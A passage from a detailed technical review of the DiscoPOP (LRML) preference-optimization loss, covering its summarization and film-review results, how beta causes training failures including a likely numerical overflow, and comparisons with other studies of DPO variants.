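| KTO | 85.34 ± 1.18 | 80.26 | 51.15 ± 1.54 | 50.0 |
| LRML (DiscoPOP) | 87.63 ± 1.10 | 81.88 | 53.46 ± 1.52 | 55.10 |
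| PADLL | 88.54 ± 1.05 | 76.13 | 55.34 ± 1.52 | 55.64 |
| AQFL | 85.03 ± 1.22 | 76.23 | 49.56 ± 1.53 | 50.38 |
| AQL | 81.87 ± 1.32 | 68.89 | 46.00 ± 1.54 | 50.0 |
| CELL | 86.33 ± 1.14 | 73.72 | 50.35 ± 1.52 | 51.90 |
| DBAQL | 84.71 ± 1.21 | 78.68 | 52.55 ± 1.52 | 55.14 |
| PFL | 79.84 ± 1.35 | 69.23 | 44.12 ± 1.52 | 44.57 |

LRML and DPO are within one point of each other in every column, with DPO ahead in the first three and LRML in the last. DPO's lead on the two raw win rates is about 0.4 combined standard errors, so they are effectively tied. DBAQL's loss is nearly identical to DPO's, but its win rate against the preferred summaries is 3.6 points lower, which is another indication of how noisy the results are.

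The figures near 88% overstate the benefit of preference training. Lu and colleagues label the opponent "Human Preference", but *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that a language model wrote these summaries and humans only chose them. The SFT model was probably already much better than that older model. The DPO model beats the preferred summaries 88% of the time and the SFT model 54% of the time. If win rates follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the SFT model would beat the preferred summaries about 86% of the time, and preference training would have added only about two points.

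The comparison with the SFT model is therefore more informative, and it shows only small gains. The best raw win rate in summarization is 55%, whereas every loss reached at least 68% in dialogue. The models trained with AQL and PFL were worse than the SFT model they started from. One possible reason is that the policy is trained to tell apart two summaries that are both worse than what it already writes.

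The settings may also have limited the results. DPO's developers used a β of 0.5 for this task and said they had barely tuned it. Lu and colleagues used 0.05 with a different model and learning rate, so 0.5 would not necessarily have been better for them. But nobody looked for the best β for either loss, and the two losses, which performed equally well at 0.05, might differ at other values.

### Problems with the length correction

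Lu and colleagues report every length-controlled standard error as 0.00, for the reason given in the previous section. They write that omitting the instruction term from the regression has only a small effect on the metric, which may be true of the win rates but not of their standard errors.

Other figures in these columns also look odd. KTO and AQL have raw win rates of 51.15% and 46.00% against the SFT model, but both have a length-controlled rate of exactly 50.0%. Without the instruction term, the regression gives 50% only when its estimate of the model's strength is zero. Dubois and colleagues fit the regression with a penalty that shrinks its coefficients towards zero, and with so little data the penalty may have reduced the estimate to zero.

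Against the preferred summaries, the length correction lowers DPO's win rate by 5 points, SLiC's by 20 and PADLL's by 12, which moves PADLL from first place to sixth. If these drops are real, models trained with the different losses wrote summaries of quite different lengths, but Lu and colleagues don't report the lengths. The drops don't show which models wrote longer summaries either, because a judge told to value concise summaries could favour short ones. The correction changes scores so much that a one-point gap between LRML and DPO means little.

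### What the other losses add

The summarization results give some evidence that the modulation weight helps. CELL, the version with a fixed mix, scores below LRML in all four columns. The raw gaps are 1.3 and 3.1 points, or 0.8 and 1.4 standard errors, so neither would be convincing alone. But CELL also did worse on AlpacaEval, and the summarization models were newly trained, so a single unlucky training run can't explain both results.

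AQFL was among the top three losses on every AlpacaEval dialogue measure, but on summaries it only matched the SFT model. PADLL was first in three of the four summarization columns, and LRML was second or third in all of them. That consistency is the best argument for using LRML on summarization, though DPO was about as consistent. As a group, the discovered losses again had no advantage. Their raw win rate against the SFT model averaged 50.2%, compared with 52.9% for DPO, SLiC and KTO.

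### The film-review task

The second task is to continue a film review so that it is positive. The prompt is the first 2 to 8 tokens of a review from the IMDb dataset, and the model writes up to 60 more. Lu and colleagues started from a GPT-2 model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on IMDb reviews. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (2024), whose set-up they followed, lists GPT-2 at 124 million parameters, less than a fiftieth of the dialogue model's size.

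No human compared the reviews in the training pairs. *W2S-AlignTree* (2025) describes a similar set-up in which the fine-tuned GPT-2 writes two continuations of a truncated review, and a sentiment classifier determines which one counts as preferred. This kind of task is artificial, but unlike dialogue, it has a definite reward that a program can measure without a judge model.

Lu and colleagues evaluated the results with a larger sentiment classifier, based on the language model RoBERTa, and averaged its scores over ten sets of generated reviews with different random seeds. They also measured the KL divergence from the reference model. DPO's developers had used the same RoBERTa classifier both to label the training pairs and to grade the results. Lu and colleagues took ready-made pairs scored by a separate reward model, so the reward they measured, which they call a proxy for ground truth,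 is probably not exactly the one behind the labels. This difference makes the test a little less clean, but it also reduces what a policy gains from exploiting the quirks of one classifier.

### Reading reward against KL divergence

A model can earn a high reward and still be useless. For example, a model that answered every prompt with "I loved this wonderful film" would score close to 1. The evaluation therefore also uses KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's behaviour has moved from its original behaviour. Each trained model is plotted with KL divergence on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis, so the best models are near the top left corner.

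No policy can reach that corner exactly. Suppose half of the reference model's reviews are positive and the trained policy raises this to 95%. The cheapest way to do so is to write positive and negative reviews just as before, only in different proportions. This costs a KL divergence of

0.95 × log(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.5) ≈ 0.49

Any divergence beyond that came from changes that did not make the reviews more positive, such as a narrower vocabulary, and a better loss produces less of it.

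Training a model at each of several values of β gives a series of points, called a frontier, showing reward against KL divergence. One loss is clearly better than another if its frontier is higher at every KL divergence. Comparing LRML and DPO at the same β is less fair. When the choice between two responses is close, β restrains LRML less than it restrains DPO, so we should expect LRML to get some extra reward.

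The frontier in *Direct Preference Optimization* comes from 22 training runs, measured every 100 steps. Lu and colleagues plot one point per trained model, at six values of β from 0.025 to 1.0. They leave out 0.01, 2.5 and 5, where LRML did not train properly. Their KL axis goes up to 1.4, while the PPO runs in *Direct Preference Optimization* had KL targets of 3 to 12 for a whole review. Lu and colleagues do not say whether they measured KL per token or per review, so the two sets of values can't be compared.

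### Where LRML beats DPO

Lu and colleagues report that LRML achieves higher reward and lower KL divergence than DPO at β values of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1. This is the strongest result for DiscoPOP outside dialogue, because a weaker restraint cannot explain it. Weakening the restraint should raise the divergence along with the reward.

"Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models" reports that LRML "generally" keeps a higher reward than DPO at β values of 0.5 and 1.0. It makes no claim about LRML's divergence at those values, so the higher reward could come from a looser restraint on divergence. It does not discuss the results at 0.25.

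The paper's account of how β affects the results is hard to follow. For both losses, it describes "increased KL-Divergence and lower rewards" at the higher values of β. Lower rewards make sense, but a larger β should reduce the divergence. In the next comparison, it describes the trend at large β as "increased KL-Divergence and rewards", which seems to mean that rewards go up. The wording may be careless. If the divergence really did rise with β, then β was not working as a restraint in these runs, and the usual reading of the frontier would need an explanation that the paper does not give.

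LRML achieves slightly higher reward than DPO, SLiC, AQFL and PADLL at β values of 0.05 and 0.1, and about the same reward at 0.5 and 1.0. This comparison covers only reward. The vertical axis runs from 0.86 to 0.98, so GPT-2 learned to write positive reviews most of the time with every one of these losses, which left little room for one to stand out. Lu and colleagues do not plot CELL, so the film-review results can't be used to judge whether the modulation weight matters.

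Averaging over ten sets of reviews removes most of the randomness from sampling, but not the randomness from training, because all ten sets come from the same trained model. Having six points per loss helps somewhat, since a lead at three neighbouring values of β is less likely to be luck than a lead at one.

### How far the loss transfers

Lu and colleagues claim a "successful transfer to held-out tasks" in their abstract. This refers to the loss function, since they trained a new model for each task. DPO's developers tested whether a trained model transfers by giving their Reddit summarizer news articles. Its summaries were preferred to the reference summaries in 36% of comparisons, against 26% for PPO. Lu and colleagues did not run a test of this kind on DiscoPOP.

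The claim of "successful transfer" holds in a weak sense, because the loss GPT-4 wrote for one dataset and one benchmark also produced a competent summarizer and a competent review writer. This was not guaranteed, since AQL and PFL made the summarizer worse. If the claim means that DiscoPOP kept its lead over DPO, it fails on summaries, and on reviews the lead was small and held over only part of the range of β. The paper's introduction describes the results more accurately when it says that DiscoPOP models "outperform or perform competitively with" existing methods.

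The two tasks complement each other fairly well. Summarization tests the loss on human preferences with a reasonably large model, but at only one β. The film reviews test it at several values of β and with a measured KL divergence, but on GPT-2, a much smaller model. DPO's developers switched to GPT-2-large, about six times the size, because they found that the default models wrote low-quality text. A lead on 60-token reviews by GPT-2 is weak evidence about models that write long answers, and the loss had no lead on the 7-billion-parameter summarizer, which is closer to such models.

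More training runs would have been feasible on the film reviews, since one run takes about 30 minutes on four GPUs. Training DPO and LRML five times at each of the six values of β would take 30 hours and show whether the lead at low β is larger than the variation between runs.

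## What happens when beta changes

Lu and colleagues ran the film-review task at nine values of β from 0.01 to 5, and DiscoPOP failed at 0.01, 2.5 and 5. In DPO, β only controls how close the policy stays to the reference model, but in DiscoPOP it also affects the switch between the logistic and exponential losses. Lu and colleagues list this as a limitation, writing that the loss "re-purposed" β, and suggest splitting β into several parameters that can be tuned separately.

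### The β missing from GPT-4's code

Because GPT-4's code leaves β out of the modulation weight, the loss always goes from 1% to 99% exponential between ρ = −4.6 and ρ = 4.6. In terms of βρ, that range is ±0.046 when β is 0.01 and ±4.6 when β is 1. Changing β therefore changes the shape of the loss as well as its scale.

The search could not have exposed this fault because β never changed. Lu and colleagues found the same kind of fault in five of the seven losses they catalogued, all except PADLL and CELL. They suggest that future searches should force the language model to multiply ρ by β before using ρ in any other operation.

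With the corrected weight, σ(βρ/τ), the loss depends on βρ alone, so changing β only stretches or squeezes the curve along the ρ axis. The correction does not change the dialogue and summarization results, because those runs used β equal to τ, where the two versions agree. The film-review runs used the corrected version.

GPT-4's code at any β is the same as the corrected formula with τ set equal to β. On badly misranked pairs, its exponential part is therefore roughly

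exp(ρ) × exp(−βρ) = exp((1 − β)ρ)

This shrinks to zero if β is below 1, levels off at 1 if β is 1, and grows without limit if β is above 1. The next table gives the loss on a misranked pair with ρ = −10.

| β | GPT-4's code | Corrected formula | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.744 | 0.787 | 0.744 |
| 0.05 | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| 1 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2.5 | 3.3 million | 25.0 | 25.0 |
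| 5 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 50.0 | 50.0 |

With the original code and a β of 2.5, one such pair would outweigh the rest of its batch. The correction prevents this. Lu and colleagues warn in general terms that a loss whose shape depends on β might fail to converge or might make the model collapse.

### How the dip and the hill move

β still has two jobs after the correction, because it also sets where the dip and the hilltop fall: at ρ = −0.119/β and ρ = 0.072/β. The loss rises by 0.092 between them at every β, so a narrower stretch is also a steeper one. At ρ = 0, the slope per unit of ρ is 0.78β.

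| β | Stretch of ρ where the loss rises | Slope at ρ = 0, per unit of ρ | Shift in odds at the dip | Film-review run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −11.9 to 7.2 | 0.008 | 140,000 | mostly negative reviews |
| 0.025 | −4.7 to 2.9 | 0.020 | 115 | trained |
| 0.05 | −2.4 to 1.4 | 0.039 | 11 | trained |
| 0.1 | −1.2 to 0.7 | 0.078 | 3.3 | trained |
| 1 | −0.12 to 0.07 | 0.78 | 1.13 | trained |
| 2.5 | −0.047 to 0.029 | 1.96 | 1.05 | collapsed |
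| 5 | −0.024 to 0.014 | 3.92 | 1.02 | collapsed |

The fourth column is exp(−ρ) at the bottom of the dip, which is the factor by which the odds of the rejected answer over the chosen one have grown since training began. A pair at the bottom of the dip has moved mildly in the wrong direction when β is 0.05 and very far when β is 0.01, even though βρ, and therefore the loss, is the same in both cases.

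Lu and colleagues write that DiscoPOP takes the form of the DPO loss when β is high. With β at 5, the two losses are nearly the same except in and just around the stretch where DiscoPOP rises, which is too narrow to see on a plot of ρ from −10 to 10. But every pair starts training inside that stretch, at ρ = 0.

### Negative reviews at β = 0.01

The model trained with a beta of 0.01 wrote mostly negative reviews and earned a reward of about 0.15, while the models that trained properly earned rewards close to the top of the scale. Lu and colleagues hypothesize that the model got stuck in the loss's local minimum to the left of zero.

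The formula supports them. The policy learned to write negative reviews even though the training labels favour positive ones, and a loss that pushes pairs toward the rejected review until ρ reaches −11.9 explains this. A weak hold on the reference model could explain a policy that drifted too far or wrote gibberish, but would not by itself explain one that learned the pairs in reverse.

The slope at zero is tiny at this β, but AdamW largely makes up for that. To get past the hill, training still needs enough spread in ρ from pair to pair. The standard deviation required, about 3 at a β of 0.05, scales with 1/β:

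- at β = 0.025 it is about 6;
- at β = 0.01 it is about 15;
- at β = 2.5 it is about 0.06.

A standard deviation of 15 is large for short film reviews. The model trained with a beta of 0.025 escaped, so the limit in these runs was between 0.01 and 0.025.

The limit may be lower for models that write long answers, because ρ tends to vary more between pairs when the answers are longer. DiscoPOP might therefore train normally on dialogue with β = 0.01, but Lu and colleagues did not test this.

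GPT-4's original code would probably not have done better. At a β of 0.01, its dip is at ρ = −4.1, much closer to zero than the corrected loss's dip, but its hill is about two and a half times as high. The spread needed to get past the hill is roughly 16, almost the same as for the corrected loss.

### The collapse at β = 2.5 and 5

At the two highest values of beta, Lu and colleagues saw the loss spike sharply. After that, the recorded loss was 0 and the model's outputs were NaN. NaN ("not a number") is the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation, such as zero times infinity.

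The loss of exactly 0 probably comes from the logging. A zero loss would normally mean that the model ranked every pair perfectly, which is impossible if its outputs are NaN. By default, Hugging Face's trainer replaces NaN and infinite values in the logged loss with the average for the current logging window. If every loss in the window is NaN, that average stays at zero.

Lu and colleagues offer two explanations. The one that covers all three failures is that the search used only β = 0.05. This is true, but it doesn't explain what went wrong, and training worked at five other values that the search never used (0.025, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1).

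The paper's other explanation is a large gradient in the non-convex part of the loss, which it suggests gradient clipping could fix. Clipping shrinks the whole gradient whenever its size exceeds a limit. The rising stretch gets steeper as β grows, but its steepest slope is 0.82β, while DPO's slope on a badly misranked pair is close to −β. The gradients in the non-convex part are therefore no larger than those DPO can produce at the same β.

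The gradient changes unusually fast on the rising stretch. At a β of 2.5, the slope swings from about +2.0 to −1.9 as ρ rises by 0.1, so two nearly identical pairs can receive strong pushes in opposite directions. This could make the first few updates erratic. But a spread of 0.06 outweighs the backward push, and almost any update would produce that. If the spike came well into training, the non-convex part is an unlikely cause, but Lu and colleagues do not say when it came.

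Gradient clipping was probably on for the film reviews, unless Lu and colleagues disabled it. They adapted their training code from Hugging Face's alignment-handbook, which builds on the TRL library, and TRL limits the gradient's size to 1.0 by default.

### A numerical overflow

Another possible cause is the way computers store numbers. This explanation is based on a calculation from the published formula, and Lu and colleagues do not discuss it.

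The largest number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and its natural logarithm is 88.7. Suppose βρ for one pair falls below −88.7. Then:

1. The exponential loss, exp(−βρ), is too large to store, and the computer records it as infinity.
2. The modulation weight is σ(−88.7/0.05) = σ(−1,774), or about 10⁻⁷⁷⁰. The smallest positive 32-bit number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the weight becomes exactly zero.
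3. The code multiplies the two, and zero times infinity is NaN.
4. The average loss over the batch is NaN, and so is its gradient.
5. The optimizer adds this gradient to the model's parameters, which become NaN too. Every later output is then NaN.

Mathematically, the product in step 3 is almost zero, and the loss on this pair is a harmless 88.7. The failure comes from computing the two factors separately. GPT-4's code for the exponential part, as printed in the paper, is `torch.exp(-self.beta * logits)`, with no cap on the exponent. The correction changes the weight but not this line. DPO avoids the problem because PyTorch's log-sigmoid function handles inputs of this size.

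The value of ρ at which the overflow happens depends on β:

| β | Overflow when ρ is below |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | −1,774 |
| 1 | −89 |
| 2.5 | −35 |
| 5 | −18 |

This fits the pattern of the failures quite well. At a β of 0.05, the threshold is almost impossible to reach. At a β of 5, a 60-token rejected review would cross it if each token became about a third more likely than under the reference model and the chosen review's likelihood stayed the same. At 2.5, each token would have to become about 80% more likely, and at 1, more than four times as likely.

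Still, overflow is unlikely to be the only cause of the failure. A high β is supposed to keep the policy close to the reference model. At a β of 5, a pair with a ρ of 0.4 already has a βρ of 2, where the loss has only a small gradient. For any pair to reach −18, something must first have moved the policy far from the reference model. The spike could be a sign of that, and the overflow could then have turned a bad update into a permanent failure.

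Bfloat16, the 16-bit format that Lu and colleagues used for dialogue, covers almost the same range as 32-bit numbers, so the threshold would be the same. Half precision, an older 16-bit format, has a maximum value of 65,504. An exponential computed in that format would overflow at βρ = −11.1, or ρ = −4.4 when β is 2.5.

Clipping can't repair a gradient that already contains NaN. It computes the size of the whole gradient and uses that to rescale every entry. If one entry is NaN, the size is NaN, and rescaling makes every entry NaN. Clipping might still help by preventing the bad update that sends ρ so low.

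This explanation would be easy to check by logging the lowest βρ in each batch and seeing whether it passed −88.7 just before the first NaN. With the corrected loss, a pair can't contribute more than about 89 before it turns into NaN, so a spike into the thousands would mean that the weight lacked its β after all. The film-review sweep also covered DPO, but Lu and colleagues do not report how it did at 2.5 and 5. If DPO also spiked there but recovered, the exponential term would be the likely reason that DiscoPOP did not.

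The remedy is to combine the two factors before taking the exponential. With x standing for βρ, the exponential part can be written as

`torch.exp(F.logsigmoid(x / tau) - x)`

This equals σ(x/τ) × exp(−x), but when τ is below 1 the exponent never becomes large and positive, so nothing overflows. Replacing NaN with zero in the finished loss would not be enough, because the gradient calculation would still multiply zero by the stored infinity and return NaN. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* explains how to substitute a custom loss in the DPO trainer, so the change needs only a few lines.

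### Choosing β and τ in practice

In TRL, a user selects DiscoPOP with `loss_type="discopop"` and sets τ with `discopop_tau`, which defaults to 0.05. `beta` defaults to 0.1, twice the value used in the dialogue and summarization experiments. These defaults are reasonable, since DiscoPOP did better than DPO on the film reviews at a β of 0.1, but they aren't the settings used for the AlpacaEval scores.

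Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which lists settings for reproducing published methods, gives 0.05 for both parameters and a learning rate of 5e-7. Its batch size of 64 pairs per GPU matches the original 128 pairs per update only on two GPUs without gradient accumulation. It keeps TRL's defaults of three passes over the data and a linear decay of the learning rate, whereas Lu and colleagues used two passes and a cosine schedule.

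The documentation describes 0.05 as the paper's recommended value of τ. Lu and colleagues chose it to match the β in the search and report no runs with any other τ, so it is better seen as a by-product of the search than as a tuned setting.

With τ at 0.05, the safest range for β is 0.025 to 1, where all the film-review models trained properly. Sakana AI mentions "many nice properties" across various hyperparameters in its announcement, which fits this range but not the extremes. The lower limit matters more in practice, because a β of 0.01 is common. The *Paper Index* lists that value for several methods, including WPO, a version of DPO that weights pairs by how probable their answers are under the policy. Changing only the loss in such a recipe to DiscoPOP could produce a model that prefers the rejected answers.

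Anyone who needs a lower β should consider raising τ as well. The shape of the loss as a function of βρ depends only on τ, and the rising stretch disappears once τ reaches about 0.11. At a τ of 0.15, the slope at the start of training is −0.24 in units of βρ, so the first update goes in the right direction but is about half as strong as DPO's. At 0.3, the slope is −0.49, almost the same as DPO's −0.50. τ should stay below 1, because above that the exponential loss dominates on badly misranked pairs.

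Changing τ in proportion to β, by contrast, restores the behaviour of GPT-4's original code. The switch between the two losses then stays at the same values of ρ, but the shape of the loss changes with β. No choice of τ keeps both the switch and the shape the same, so a sweep over β at one fixed τ also moves the switch. A small grid, with τ at 0.05, 0.15 and 0.3 for each β, would help to separate the effect of the restraint from that of the blend.

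## What other groups have found and how the loss is used

A search of preprints and the web found no paper from outside the original team that reports results for DiscoPOP. The search did not include the name LRML, so it could have missed papers that use only that name. Lu and colleagues published their paper in the main track of NeurIPS 2024, so it was peer reviewed, but reviewers do not normally retrain the models.

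The outside evidence is indirect because other groups have searched for losses in a different way or compared DPO with variants other than DiscoPOP.

### A search on simulated robots

Alfano and colleagues also searched for preference losses automatically, but on simulated robots, where the true reward is known. They describe their approach as complementary to DiscoPOP, which they did not run. In the DiscoPOP search, GPT-4 rewrote the outer curve f, whereas their method can also replace the logarithm that turns probabilities into scores, so someone could combine the two.

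In Alfano and colleagues' main task, a simulated four-legged robot that already walks well has to learn to stop using one leg. It learns from 1,280 pairs of recorded walks, with one walk in each pair marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Before this training, the robot gets a reward of 1,700 on the new task, while a robot trained directly on the task gets 3,900. To imitate mistakes by human raters, the researchers flipped 10% or 30% of the labels in some versions of the dataset.

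Another group wrote the loss as a small neural network and evolved its weights. They tried 256 versions of the loss in each of 256 generations, training about 65,000 robots in total. Each robot's score was its average true reward over 100 walks. In the search that found DiscoPOP, GPT-4 had only about 100 trained models to learn from, each with one noisy MT-Bench score.

The table gives the average reward of 25 robots per method, with standard errors.

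| Method | Correct labels | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3528 ± 58 | 3082 ± 80 | 1519 ± 140 |
| IPO | 3618 ± 44 | 3162 ± 66 | 1133 ± 115 |
| SimPO | 3683 ± 78 | 2314 ± 752 | −3828 ± 341 |
| Evolved loss, with reference model | 3701 ± 52 | 3490 ± 95 | 2074 ± 136 |
| Evolved loss, with SFT term | 3931 ± 69 | 3834 ± 82 | 3417 ± 82 |

SimPO is a popular variant of DPO that drops the reference model, averages the log-probability over an answer's tokens, and requires a fixed margin between the two answers. The first evolved loss comes from the search with 10% of labels flipped, and the second from the search with 30% flipped. Like SimPO, the second loss has no reference model, and it adds a term that rewards the robot for imitating the preferred walk.

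The first evolved loss is the more useful comparison for DiscoPOP because it has the same structure as DPO. It beats DPO by 408 points (3.3 combined standard errors) with 10% of the labels flipped, and by 555 points (2.8 combined standard errors) with 30% flipped. When the search had to keep the logistic curve and could change only the logarithm, it found DPO again. The improvement therefore depended on changing the outer curve, which is the part that GPT-4 rewrote. This is good evidence that a search can find a better curve than the logistic, at least for one task. Alfano and colleagues tuned the settings of every baseline for each version of the dataset, so DPO was not at a disadvantage in tuning, although the search did optimize the new loss on this same task.

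Losses designed by people mostly push hardest on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. But the loss evolved with 30% of labels flipped drops the preference push on those pairs, leaving only the imitation term, and pushes harder as the policy's preference for the better walk grows. DiscoPOP and PADLL also shift weight from misranked to well-ranked pairs, though far less.

### The same idea on language models

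Alfano and colleagues then tried their evolved losses on language models. The losses with an evolved outer curve, which had done best on the robots, performed poorly. The researchers suggest that these losses had overfitted to the robot task, where the data covered most situations the robot could meet. Preference data covers only a tiny part of what a language model might write, so a loss that keeps pushing harder on pairs the model already ranks correctly can push it too far. The curves had also been evolved on only a narrow range of inputs, and behaved irregularly outside it.

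DiscoPOP is less affected by this problem because its extra push over DPO shrinks as ρ grows. GPT-4's search also scored candidate losses on a language model from the start.

For the main language model test, Alfano and colleagues designed a loss by hand, based on what they had learned from the robot experiments. Their Temporally-Aware Mirror Preference Optimization (TA-MPO) mostly trains the model to imitate chosen answers early in training, then switches to SimPO's loss towards the end. The next table compares DPO with the best of three versions of TA-MPO. It gives AlpacaEval win rates in percent, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. LC again stands for length-controlled.

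| Model and preference data | DPO | TA-MPO | DPO, LC | TA-MPO, LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, DPO Mix 7K | 30.7 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 | 31.0 | 29.1 |
| Gemma 7B, Capybara 7K | 37.9 ± 1.7 | 39.4 ± 1.7 | 32.8 | 33.8 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO Mix 7K | 32.8 ± 1.6 | 41.6 ± 1.7 | 29.5 | 30.6 |

TA-MPO leads DPO by 1.5 to 8.8 points on the raw win rate. With length control, it leads by about one point in two rows and trails by two points in the other, so longer answers probably account for much of the raw lead. In the robot experiments, where nothing like answer length distorts the score, the gains are much clearer.

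The first row uses the same pretrained model, preference pairs, β (0.05) and Hugging Face training library as the DiscoPOP search, but DPO's raw win rate is 30.7%, compared with 11.23% in the runs by Lu and colleagues. The two setups used different judges and SFT models. Alfano and colleagues also trained with LoRA, which uses less compute because it adjusts only a small set of added parameters, and went through the preference pairs once instead of twice. The gap of almost 20 points between the two DPO results shows that a win rate means little outside its own comparison.

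It also means that one extra run with DiscoPOP would have given a rough direct test, though not a fully independent one, since Jakob Foerster worked on both papers.

A smaller experiment by Alfano and colleagues is relevant to DiscoPOP's main difference from DPO, its stronger push on pairs that the policy has recently begun to rank correctly. SimPO's margin has a similar effect, because a larger margin keeps the push strong for longer. Alfano and colleagues raised the margin from 0 to 10 for Gemma 7B. On DPO Mix 7K, the raw win rate rose from 30.5% to 33.6% and the length-controlled rate from 26.1% to 27.1%. On Capybara 7K, neither rate changed by more than 0.2 points. They conclude that a large margin helps, but it seems to have helped only on DPO Mix 7K, the dataset that GPT-4's search used.

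### Twenty variants of DPO

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether new preference losses beat DPO in general. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with DPO and 19 other losses, five times each, changing only the loss and its settings. DiscoPOP was not among the losses tested. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. The score is the share of 1,319 test problems that the trained model solves, so scoring requires no judge model and answer length cannot affect it.

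| Loss | What it changes | Accuracy (%) | Difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | adds imitation of the chosen answer, drops the reference model | 53.9 ± 0.6 | +4.1 |
| IPO | squared loss | 52.4 ± 0.8 | +2.6 |
| Hinge | hinge loss | 49.9 ± 2.4 | +0.1 |
| DPO | | 49.8 ± 2.3 | |
| SimPO | averages over tokens, adds a margin, drops the reference model | 38.2 ± 2.1 | −11.5 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations between runs. Because one of 19 variants could easily beat DPO by luck, Li applied a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for significance when there are many comparisons. After the correction, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that people can safely use plain DPO. Li also points to a similar finding about generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, where most of the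 proposed losses did no better than the original in a controlled comparison.

IPO and the hinge loss are the methods in this table most similar to DiscoPOP, because they also keep ρ and change only the curve. Both scored within three points of DPO. SimPO, which changed the input to the curve as well as the curve itself, did much worse. This fits the idea that the choice of curve matters less than its input, but ORPO also changed the input and came first.

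But Li's test could easily have missed a real improvement. Li says that five runs per loss give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. With a standard deviation of about two points and the corrected threshold, the true difference would have to be around seven points for that chance of detection. ORPO's 4.1-point lead did not pass the threshold, and a lead as small as DiscoPOP's over DPO on AlpacaEval would have had almost no chance of passing.

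A bug also kept the random seed from reaching the code that shuffles the data, so runs with different seeds trained on the pairs in the same order. For 12 of the 20 losses, all five runs ended with exactly the same training loss, which is hard to reconcile with accuracies that vary between runs for every loss in the comparison. After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods three times each. The standard deviation was then 0.6 points for DPO but still about 1.8 for SimPO and KTO.

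Li used each loss's published default settings without tuning them. Many people would use a new loss this way, but it can hide how well the loss can perform. For example, Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that DPO came out in May 2023 and that people needed until about the fall to find data and settings that made it work.

Comparing model sizes gives another reason for caution. Li trained DPO, IPO and SimPO on larger models too, and the order changed:

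| Loss | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

The order at 7 billion parameters is the reverse of the order at 1.5 billion. Part of the reason is formatting, as SimPO's 7-billion-parameter model was especially good at giving answers in the form the grading script expects. The larger models also used LoRA, but Li compared LoRA with full training at 3 billion parameters and found little difference. Because of the seed bug, the 7-billion-parameter scores have no useful error estimate, so the gaps of about two points could be chance. But SimPO's rise from more than ten points behind DPO to roughly level with it is too large to be chance.

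This adds to the doubts about DiscoPOP's lead on the film reviews, which came from GPT-2, a much smaller model than any of these.

The gaps also nearly disappeared on tasks outside the training data. Among Li's 1.5-billion-parameter models, the methods, including a reinforcement learning method and plain supervised fine-tuning, differed by up to 19 points on GSM8K. The same methods were within 0.54 points of each other on MATH, a set of competition problems, and within 0.47 on three tests of general reasoning. Lu and colleagues both trained and tested DiscoPOP on general dialogue, so their results do not show whether any advantage would carry over to a different kind of task.

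A better test would be cheap to run with Li's code, which needs only one function for a new loss. The roughly 240 runs in the paper took about 235 GPU-hours and cost around $705, or $3 per run on average. With a standard deviation of 2.2 points, about 20 runs each of DPO and DiscoPOP would give an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference at the usual significance threshold, for a total of roughly $120. The test should avoid the extreme values of β at which DiscoPOP fails to train, because the result would otherwise mostly reflect those failures.

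### Giving every method the same tuning

Unlike Li, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, tuned every method. They compared 17 training methods on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering questions helpfully and harmlessly. They gave each method the same computing budget and a grid of three values for each of three settings, which they chose after talking to the methods' inventors. The comparison took more than 3,500 training runs.

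The top group included DPO, IPO, two reinforcement learning methods (REINFORCE and GRPO), and a method that imitates the best of several sampled answers. DiscoPOP was not on the list of methods compared. SLiC and Generalized Preference Optimization, the framework from which DiscoPOP takes its basic form, were on the list but did not make the top group.

The logistic and squared losses have quite different curves, but they did about equally well once both were tuned. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' results on summarization, where they varied β for each loss. It suggests that part of any difference between DiscoPOP and DPO at a single β could disappear with tuning. But tuning could also widen the difference, since GPT-4's search used settings chosen for DPO.

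The best settings for the same loss also varied between tasks. IPO's best learning rate was 1e-7 for summarization with a learned reward model and 1e-6 for the helpfulness task. DPO's best learning rate was 1e-7 in every experiment, but the best weight on its KL term was 0.05 in one summarization experiment and 0.3 in the other. Those are the lowest and highest values in the grid, so the true best values may lie outside it. A fixed setting can therefore favour different losses on different tasks.

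The ranking is limited evidence about DiscoPOP for two reasons. First, the comparison uses an online version of DPO, which collects new preferences as the policy changes, while DiscoPOP has only ever been trained on a fixed dataset. Second, the win rates are too imprecise to distinguish similar losses. They come from 200 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, and Spangher and colleagues estimate that their judge model is right only 70% of the time. If the judge's mistakes are random, they shrink a true difference of two points to 0.8.

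### What newer papers compare against

A recent paper, *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026), does not include DiscoPOP among its baselines. It compares a new method, DPOP, with DPO, SimPO and AlphaDPO, a variant whose margin depends on the policy and the reference model. If researchers considered DiscoPOP a serious rival to DPO, papers proposing new losses would use it as a baseline. Sun writes that several other variants gave no consistent gain over SimPO and were often harder to tune, but does not name them, so it is unclear whether DiscoPOP was one of them.

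The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.8 | 66.9 |
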